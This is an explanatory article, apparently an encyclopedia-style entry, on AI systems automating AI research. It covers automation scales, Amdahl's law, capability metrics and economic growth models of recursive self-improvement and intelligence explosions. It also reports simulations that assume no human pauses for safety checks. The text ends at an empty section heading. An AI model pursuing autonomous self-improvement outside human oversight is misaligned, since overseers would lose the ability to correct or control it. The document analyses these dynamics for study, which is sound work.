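# Automated AI research and the pace of AI progress, compared with printing, computing and the internet

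## What automated AI research is and how its speed is measured

Automated AI research means AI systems doing, in part or in full, work that human AI researchers and engineers would otherwise do. At the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, engineers already hand much of their coding to those models, and AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps) run some experiments. This work produces better AI, which can do more of the work, so the time between one generation of models and the next may shrink, though people disagree widely about how much. Printing, computers and the internet, which each changed how fast knowledge grew, are the nearest thing to a precedent.

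### The work and its inputs

Work on a new model begins with ideas, such as a change to the training method that might help or a guess at why the last model misbehaved. Researchers pick the few worth trying, write and debug the code for an experiment, and collect or generate the data it needs. They run the experiment, usually on a small model, read the results and return to the list of ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in roughly these terms. Once enough changes have worked at small scale, the company combines them in one large training run. That run uses a great many chips for a long time, and engineers have to monitor it and sometimes intervene on a hunch. Evaluations then test what the finished model can do and whether it is safe to release.

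Labour supplies the ideas, the code, the choice of data and the interpretation of results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of computing power (compute): running experiments, training models, and running finished models (inference), which now include the agents that help with research. Automation replaces labour with inference compute, but does not by itself provide more compute for experiments or training. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them if an agent writes the code, although a good agent might find an experiment that settles the same question with less compute.

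Models improve partly through more training compute and partly through software progress, which is the improvement that comes from better algorithms, data and training methods on a fixed amount of hardware. Researchers usually measure software progress by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is a factor of about 2.5 per year. Automated research affects software progress first.

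### From assistance to a self-built successor

How much AI can contribute to AI research varies widely by task. AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) judged engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Success also varies within engineering. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that its agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs and a 25% success rate at writing the code that serves models to users.

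In _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, proposes tracking automation task by task. O*NET is the US government's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. The automation scale described in Mint's _AI's role in building AI surging?_ runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

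Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an incident that gives an idea of work near AL4. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting after another, found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The engineer still chose the problem, whereas at AL5 the system would also notice it, decide what to do and deploy the fix with nobody involved.

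Building a successor unaided is much harder than reaching AL5 on a single task, because it requires autonomy on every task in the cycle, including choosing what to work on. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research work at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" once AI can make improvements as good as human researchers' at equal cost, but note that a company might still keep its researchers because of regulation or because new methods take time to spread.

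### Good's argument, and what people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

The idea that such a process might run away goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He argued that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge reproduces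 in *Technological Singularity*.

The forecast was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The argument's weak point is the word "unquestionably". As Cunningham and colleagues object, a machine may well be able to improve on itself even if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or has to wait for chips or data. In either case, the improvements can gradually stop.

Most people now call the process "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, but they define it differently. Anthropic defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. OpenAI defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. RSI is already under way by OpenAI's definition but has not begun by Anthropic's, although the two companies don't disagree about any facts. Some writers extend the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement,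 which Cunningham and colleagues remark could cover almost everything since the dawn of humanity.

They prefer to ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning progress that keeps getting faster without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. A company could reach that point with people still involved, as long as it did not need more and more of them. It could also automate every task and still not reach it, if new ideas became scarce quickly enough.

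### Faster tasks, faster researchers, faster programmes

"AI makes research ten times faster" can be a claim about a task, a person or a whole research programme. Claude diagnosed the crash in about two hours, while Anthropic thought two to three days was normal. With eight-hour days, that is a speed-up of 8 to 12 times for one task. A person's speed-up depends on their output across all their work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was about 4 times what they would produce without AI, and Anthropic suspects that the true number was lower. A programme's speed-up depends on how soon the next equally large advance arrives. A forum post, *Four views of AI automation*, distinguishes similarly between the model, the researcher and the lab, and adds the economy as a further level.

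These numbers can differ widely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Part of the gap comes from the baselines, since staff were already using AI tools before that October. Self-reports also tend to be too high. But even if everyone reported accurately, a gap would remain because of what computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

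Take a project of 100 days, 50 of them spent writing code and 50 waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding 10 times faster, those 50 days become 5. The waiting still takes 50, so the project takes 55 days and the whole goes 100/55, or about 1.8, times faster. In general, if a share $p$ of the original time goes $s$ times faster and the rest does not change, the speed-up of the whole is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

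If $p$ is one half, even instantaneous coding would only double the pace. If $p$ is 0.9 and $s$ is 10, the project goes 5.3 times faster, and no value of $s$ can make it more than 10 times faster. Faster coding also makes waiting a larger share of the project's time, which rises from half to 91% when $p$ is one half and $s$ is 10. Human review of code became a new bottleneck at Anthropic in the same way once Claude was writing so much of the code.

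The formula assumes a fixed list of work, but in real research automation can change the list. Automated labour can replace some of the slow part, for instance by catching a bug before it wastes a week of compute, which makes the speedup larger than the formula predicts. It can also go into work that nobody would otherwise have done, in which case the labour saved overstates the speedup. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but the programme did not gain four years, because nobody was going to spend that long on the fixes.

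### One-time and growing speed-ups

A research programme that doubles its pace once and stays there does in two years what would have taken four. Suppose instead that the pace doubles after each year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, because each advance makes the AI a better researcher. The first year's worth then takes a full year, the second half a year, the third a quarter and the fourth an eighth, for a total of 1.875 years. The table also includes a case of slower acceleration, in which the pace goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 times the old one.

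| Progress, in old-pace years | Calendar years at a constant doubled pace | Calendar years if the pace goes 1, 2, 3, 4… | Calendar years if the pace goes 1, 2, 4, 8… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.08 | 1.875 |
| 8 | 4 | 2.72 | 1.99 |

In the last column, the total time stays below two years for any amount of progress. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as this kind of growth, which becomes unlimited in finite time. No physical process could follow the column for ever, and they stress that an acceleration can start and later run out. In the middle case, progress also speeds up indefinitely, but it remains finite at any given time. At four old-pace years, the three cases are within about ten weeks of each other, so someone who knew only that four years' worth of progress had taken about two years could not tell which case applied.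 METR's 1.9 is a single ratio of this kind. Telling the cases apart requires measuring whether the ratio keeps rising.

### Two rulers for AI progress

All of this requires defining how much progress counts as a year's worth. A single benchmark, or standard test for AI models, is a poor measure because strong models soon score near 100%, and the test can no longer show improvement.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks, 41 in Epoch AI's current description, into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and fit all of these at once to the known results with

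$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one tie the two together, so that GPT-2 and a model of 2026 can sit on the same scale without ever having taken the same test. Epoch fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains. The highest score in early November 2026 was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. METR's figure of 1.9 rests on Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI.

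Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than their fit predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. A company that focuses on coding could therefore be progressing faster or slower than its index suggests, depending on the skill considered.

METR's time horizon uses a more tangible unit, the working time of skilled humans. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR pooled three sets of tasks, ranging from software chores that take a few seconds to research problems that can take experts eight hours, and measured difficulty by the time human experts need. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours means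 that it succeeds about half the time on test tasks that take a person 12 hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes.

*The latest AI scaling graph* (Marcus, 2025) objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty and to the 50% bar. The first objection has force, since a task can take a person all day because it is tedious rather than hard. The choice of bar affects the level more than the trend. Anthropic notes that the trendline looks the same at 80% reliability, though the horizon is much shorter. A more practical problem is that METR is running out of long enough tasks, so it could only put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours.

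The choice of measure also affects what counts as acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI score closely tracks the *logarithm* of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85). At the rate they measured, a steady rise in the score corresponds to a time horizon that grows about 7.6-fold a year, so the same history looks like a constant pace on one measure and exponential growth on the other. A "doubled pace" on the ECI means only that the score rises by twice as many points a year as before.

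Both measures leave out much of what matters. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train models towards them. Chan and colleagues add that most tests of research ability cover software engineering and neglect generating and ranking ideas, which people still do better than AI.

### Two ways for a technology to compound

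Arguably most technologies, including AI, feed back into their own development, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. When comparing AI with earlier technologies, it helps to ask how each one does this.

A technology's effects can compound when it spreads knowledge to more people. A printed book reaches readers whom a manuscript would have missed, and a few of them make discoveries, which are then printed too. The internet works largely the same way. Because people make the discoveries, this process can go no faster than they can learn and think, however cheap the copies become.

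A technology can also compound by helping to build its own next version, as when engineers design a processor with software that runs on the previous one. A better tool then directly shortens the next round of design. Computing is the clearest case before AI. Chip-design software took over calculation and checking, a large share of the work ($p$ in Amdahl's law), but people still had to decide what to build. AI can compound by either route, but the case for a runaway acceleration depends on the second, and on whether AI can also take over the work still left to people.

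## Growth models of a technology that improves itself

To work out whether automated research would keep accelerating, economists take an equation for research done by people and replace the people with the technology that the research produces.

### Research by people

Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is

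$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

$A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $dA/dt$ is how much efficiency improves per month or year.

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how adding researchers affects the pace of progress. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If it is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast ($2^{0.6}$), because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

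The exponent $1-\beta$ describes the effect of what researchers have already found. Past discoveries can help, by providing better tools, or hinder, because the easy ones are gone. It is easier to see which effect wins after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the percentage growth rate:

$$g = \frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}.$$

If $\beta$ is above zero and the research staff stays the same size, efficiency grows by a smaller percentage each year. With $\beta$ at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as long as the last. Efficiency still rises without limit, but eventually only as the square of the time elapsed, far slower than exponential growth.

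Steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. $L^{\lambda}$ must rise as fast as $A^{\beta}$, so $A$ grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as the number of researchers. Most industries seem to work this way. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has required more and more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

An invention such as printing affects the equation mainly through $L$. Suppose that cheap books double the number of people who can contribute to a field. The pace jumps by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$ and then, if the number of contributors stays at its new level, gradually falls as discoveries become harder. The field stays ahead of where it would have been, but it would keep accelerating only if the labour supply itself grew faster and faster.

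### When the technology supplies the labour

For a long time, the human population grew faster as it got larger. According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, it took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the common era, then 660 years to double again, then 140, 60 and 40. More people could farm more land and had more ideas about how to farm it, so food production more than doubled each time the population did. Population growth has since slowed, and the three researchers argue that any such acceleration is only the steep part of an S-curve.

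With AI, the loop is more direct. Suppose that AI can do all the work of AI research and that the stock of chips is fixed. If someone finds a way to run the same AI on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then proportional to efficiency, $L = kA$ for some constant $k$, and the growth rate becomes

$$g = \frac{(kA)^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}} = k^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

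A rise in $A$ now has two opposite effects. It enlarges the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by $A^{\lambda}$, and it uses up easy ideas, which divides the growth rate by $A^{\beta}$. Growth accelerates only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently if the returns parameter

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

is above 1. If $r$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, it slows down, even though AI does all the work and the workforce never stops growing.

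$r$ is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The threshold is 1 because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. If the next doubling of efficiency needs twice the effort, the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time as the last one. If it needs less than twice the effort, it comes sooner.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization Constraints Could Delay a Technological Singularity* explains that people usually estimate $r$ from history, by checking whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. Some of these estimates are above 1 and others are below it.

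### Ten doublings

The value of $r$ determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. That depends on the difference between the exponents, since each doubling takes $q = 2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes $T$ months, ten doublings take

$$T \times \frac{1-q^{10}}{1-q}$$

months, unless $q$ is 1, when they simply take $10T$.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months and $\beta$ is 0.5. That is roughly the recent doubling time from software improvements alone, according to the figures used in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024.

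| $\lambda$ | $r$ | Second doubling (months) | Tenth doubling (months) | All ten (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 34 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 15 |

At $\lambda = 0.6$, progress meets the condition for an explosion, but the acceleration saves only 11 months out of 45. At $\lambda = 1$, the tenth doubling takes six days, and under the equation, infinitely many more doublings would all occur in the following two weeks. After two doublings, the cases with $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.6$ are still only 19 days apart.

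Two research fields with the same $r$ can also accelerate at different rates. If $\lambda$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.2, $r$ is again 2, but ten doublings take 26 months instead of 15.

Chan and colleagues do the same kind of calculation with exponents averaged over estimates for three fields of AI research, 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. However, a $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, the opposite of the "stepping on toes" effect. This is hard to believe of a workforce that may include millions of AI copies. If $\lambda$ is 1 instead and $r$ stays the same, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months.

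The ten-doublings example assumes that the first doubling takes as long as it did with human researchers, although a much larger AI workforce would presumably be faster from the first day. It also makes the simplifying assumptions that efficiency can rise forever, that experiments use no compute or at least never run short of it, and that each improvement takes effect as soon as it is found.

### A jump, an acceleration and a ceiling

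In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) add some of these missing parts. Their simulation starts on the day an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold, while compute stays fixed. They assume that nobody pauses the work to understand it or check its safety.

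The first thing to estimate is how much faster software progress becomes on that day. It would be much less than 900 times, because the compute for experiments has not grown. Davidson and Houlden combine labour and compute in a single research input,

$$R = L^{\alpha} C^{1-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is compute for experiments and $\alpha$ is about 0.5. With these weights, thinking 30 times as fast makes progress $\sqrt{30}$, or 5.5, times as fast. Having 30 times as many copies helps less, because copies also step on each other's toes, and adds a factor of 2.8. Together that makes about 15. Surveys of AI researchers, one of which had only five respondents, pointed to between 10 and 28. The two authors settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI will already have collected some of the easy gains.

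After the initial speed-up, the returns parameter $r$ determines whether progress accelerates further. Since compute is fixed, doubling the labour raises the research input only by a factor of $2^{\alpha}$, so $r$ becomes $\lambda\alpha/\beta$. The assumed values of $r$ range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

The last main parameter is the distance to physical limits, since there is a minimum amount of computing power that any algorithm would need to match a human expert. Davidson and Houlden put the room for improvement at between 6 and 16 factors of ten. They estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about $10^{24}$ computer operations, against an assumed $10^{28}$ to train the AI, which suggests about four factors of ten. Human learning is itself far from ideal, since short lifespans limit how much data people can gather and nerve signals are slow. They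 admit that their estimate of how far is largely guesswork. In the simulation, $r$ falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

They then drew values at random from these ranges and counted how often a given amount of progress occurred within a given time. A "year of progress" means a year of overall AI progress at the recent pace, about half of which they attribute to growing compute. Three years of progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress at its recent pace.

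| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% of runs | 41% of runs |
| At least 10 years | 18% of runs | 12% of runs |

With every parameter at its median, three years of progress equals 24 doublings of software in the model's units. The first doubling takes 11 days, and each of the next few takes slightly less time than the last. After eight doublings, the pace is about 16% above its first-day level. By then $r$ has fallen below 1, so progress slows again, and all 24 doublings take about ten months. They would have taken nine months if the pace had stayed at its first-day level, eight times the old pace. In the middle of the range, the result therefore comes from the jump on the first day, not from self-reinforcing growth. Acceleration matters mostly for the runs with ten or more years of progress, which need both high returns and distant limits.

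The percentages are shares of simulated runs and would change if the ranges were different. Davidson and Houlden advise taking at most one significant figure seriously and call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### Several loops at once

Both models so far begin with AI that does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities to describe a company where people still do much of it. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input. They write $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ for the elasticity of AI capabilities, $C$, with respect to algorithmic efficiency, $A$, and $\dot{A}$ for $dA/dt$. Here $C$ no longer stands for compute.

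Efficiency affects its own improvement by two routes. One is direct, through the tools and the shortage of easy ideas that past progress leaves behind. The other goes through capabilities: better algorithms make more capable AI, which finds better algorithms. To get the strength of a route, one multiplies the elasticities along it, and to get the total effect one adds up the routes. Acceleration is self-sustaining, with human labour and compute fixed, if

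$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

If the total elasticity is exactly 1, a one per cent increase in efficiency makes improvements one per cent larger, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. The earlier condition is a special case. When AI does all the research in Jones's equation, the direct elasticity is $1-\beta$ and the effect through capabilities adds $\lambda$, so the total exceeds 1 when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$.

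Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.5, 1% more efficiency makes AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up improvements by 0.5%. The total is $0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, and growth gradually fades. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that 1% more capability speeds up improvements by 0.7%, the total is 1.06 and growth accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues' provisional calibration puts AI research below the threshold in 2026, but getting closer to it.

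The elasticities can also fall again, which would end the acceleration. For example, if training a model involves two algorithms that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, because the other algorithm still needs as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than at others.

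They also distinguish the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop requires only the narrow ones, so AI might keep getting better at making AI training cheaper without improving as quickly at work that is harder to check.

Other feedback loops involve money and hardware. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, and AI can also help design the chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add the loops' $r$ values together. They put the chance of a sustained acceleration at about 50% with software alone, 75% with chip design included, and 90% if robots also build the chips. These figures are rough judgements and don't account for any human decision to slow down. The loops that involve hardware are also slower, because better software can be used almost immediately, while a chip factory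 takes years to build.

Economists disagree about how much research automation can do by itself. In their review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines that can build more machines would raise economic growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. In the simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes infinite within six years if software research is fully automated and 5% of the work in other sectors is automated as well. The simulation includes the extra research that higher output pays for, so its result is not a forecast for software alone.

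### More AI researchers or better ones

Jones's equation has only one kind of progress, $A$, but AI software improves in at least two ways. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) distinguishes efficiency improvements, which do the same thing with less compute, from capability improvements, which do something new or do it better. Developers can often choose between the two. If they learn to train an equally good model with half the compute, they can use half as much or train a better model with the same amount.

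Gains in running efficiency and training efficiency feed back into research differently. When running an AI takes half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so it is reasonable to set $L = kA$. When training takes half the compute, the company can have a more capable AI but not necessarily more copies of it. To use the same equation for this case, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the AI's value, counted in researchers, rises in proportion to training efficiency. They call this assumption potentially questionable. The value could rise more slowly than this, or it could rise faster, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Davidson and Houlden assume, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, that doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of copies. That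 assumption alone doubles their estimate of $r$.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to this way of counting. If research labour is a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students must be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. Capability, $\alpha$, is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all (Davidson and Houlden use $\alpha$ for a different quantity). Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks.

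Efficiency gains alone eventually run into the tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, $L$ human researchers can achieve no more than

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}},$$

where $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of another. If $\sigma$ is 0, this is Amdahl's law again: AI that can do 90% of tasks makes research at most ten times as productive. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the maximum is a hundred times. It is finite in both cases, so research cannot keep accelerating unless AI keeps learning new tasks.

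Capability gains alone cannot keep research from slowing. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough compute to do the work of another 1,000. If AI learns to do every task but becomes no cheaper to run, the company has the equivalent of 2,000 researchers at most, because the same compute is spread over more tasks. As ideas get harder to find, a workforce of fixed size makes slower progress.

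Tadepalli therefore has two returns parameters. If a one per cent rise in $A$ makes AI labour $\eta$ per cent more plentiful and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by $\mu$ per cent, they are

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} \quad\text{and}\quad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}.$$

Both have to exceed 1, and the smaller one limits how strongly growth can accelerate. High capability cannot make up for AI that is too expensive to run in large numbers, nor can low running costs make up for too little capability. In a rough calibration, Tadepalli finds that efficiency is the tighter constraint, with a value around 1.

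The model only partly avoids the absurd result about students. It treats an AI that gets better at a task it can already do as more efficient, so an AI with far better judgement than any person about which experiments to run is equivalent to many average ones. Tadepalli accepts this as more plausible for one task than for research as a whole. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, and it also leaves out compute for experiments.

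### Good's inference

In these models, full automation does not necessarily cause the intelligence explosion that Good called unquestionable. In the first row of the ten-doublings table, AI does all the research, but each doubling still takes longer than the last.

A slowdown of that kind could still involve enormous change. With the same exponents ($r = 0.8$) and an initial eightfold speed-up, progress is fastest on the first day and slows from then on, but it takes 30 doublings to fall back to the old pace. Those doublings take about four and a half years, compared with more than eleven at a steady 4.5 months each. Thirty doublings is a billionfold gain, and software may not have that much room to improve. If it does, over a decade's progress could happen in less than half the time, even with $r$ below 1. The size of the initial speed-up may matter more to the people living through it than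 whether an explosion happens in the strict sense.

Acceleration does not require full automation either. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks with every advance but never reaches zero. Growth can still accelerate without end if that share shrinks fast enough and AI labour becomes cheap enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. An announcement that AI does 90% of a company's research tasks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long it took to get there from 80%. The remaining tenth limits the overall pace of research if automation stops there, but it may never become the main constraint if it halves every few months.

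Every model includes the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, as $\beta$ or something equivalent. This difficulty rules out acceleration only if it outweighs the growth in research labour, so the models also count against the common argument that it makes an explosion impossible.

### Where the equations outrun the evidence

In Jones's equation with AI labour, efficiency becomes infinite by a definite date if $r$ stays above 1. This is impossible, and the equation probably becomes unreliable well before physical limits constrain efficiency.

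One reason is the time needed to turn a discovery into a working AI. The equation assumes that the workforce improves continuously. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, instead examines the "generation time", the time taken by one round of the feedback loop. He shows that growth cannot reach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger gain than the last.

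A minimum time per doubling makes little difference at first. With $\lambda$ at 1 in the ten-doublings example, a one-month minimum lengthens the total from 15 months to about 18, but the next ten doublings take ten months instead of two weeks. The real minimum could be higher, since Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their simulation in which training has to become twice as fast whenever progress does, which uses up some of the software gains, and their results barely changed. However, they assumed that training can keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates, which Ord identifies as the demanding condition.

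The equation may also overestimate what a very large workforce can do. With $\lambda$ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast. No field has ever tried an increase like this, and some problems have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models against growth of a few per cent a year. The exponents come from fields that a few thousand more researchers joined over several years, and applying them to millions of AI researchers who all start at once is a guess.

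## Estimates of research returns and bottlenecks from past data

AI has not yet taken over all the research in any field, so estimates of the returns parameter $r$ come from records of human research. The simplest method divides the growth rate of a field's output by the growth rate of the effort behind it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses the US economy as an example. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so $r$ was about 0.27. If AI research had returns that low, automating it would not lead to continued acceleration, which requires an $r$ above 1.

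### Returns in software

Software seems to do better. Erdil and colleagues estimated $r$ for several kinds of it. For chess, they used the records of Stockfish, an open-source program, from 2013 to 2024, and converted its gains in playing strength into savings in computing time. For fields with few data points, they began with wide ranges of possible values and narrowed them using the records available. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives these central estimates from Epoch AI's work:

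| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Forethought considers computer vision the most relevant of these to frontier AI. The 90% range for its $r$ is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data fit either a gradual slowdown or a rapid explosion. Preliminary work at Epoch AI suggested that $r$ for language models was at least as high.

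Forethought also made a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient per year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% per year, which gives an $r$ of 4. This compares the whole world's algorithms with one country's workforce. The families also varied widely: close to half barely improved, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. Forethought advises treating the result with great caution.

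Its best guess for AI software is an $r$ of 1 to 4. It argues that gains from better training methods multiply with gains from later improvements, such as fine-tuning a finished model or running it faster, which might double $r$. New capabilities that efficiency figures don't capture might double it again. Both doublings are judgements rather than measurements, and without them four of the five estimates in the table lie between 0.8 and 1.6.

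### What a count of researchers leaves out

These estimates mostly measure research effort by the number of researchers, or a proxy for it, and leave out compute. If researchers found better algorithms partly because they could run more experiments every year, an estimate based on headcount overstates how much of the progress came from the researchers themselves.

A headcount also misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which make deep networks easier to train and came largely from computer vision. Counting all computer vision researchers would not solve this, because most of their work has nothing to do with language models. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who assembled the US productivity data, had the same problem with the falling price of light. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped lower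 the price, and Bloom's team could not work out whose research to count.

Even within a field, it is unclear whom to count. For chess, one could count the people working on the best engines or everyone who writes game-playing programs. In a new field, the smaller group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group lowers the estimate of $r$.

Erdil and colleagues found a deeper problem in the US data. Research effort and productivity had risen together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. They could not rule out that $\lambda$ was zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. That is hard to believe, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from outside these data. One can still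 estimate $r$ by assuming that researchers matter, but the speed of an acceleration depends on $\lambda$ and $\beta$ individually, as the growth models showed.

### How far labour can replace compute

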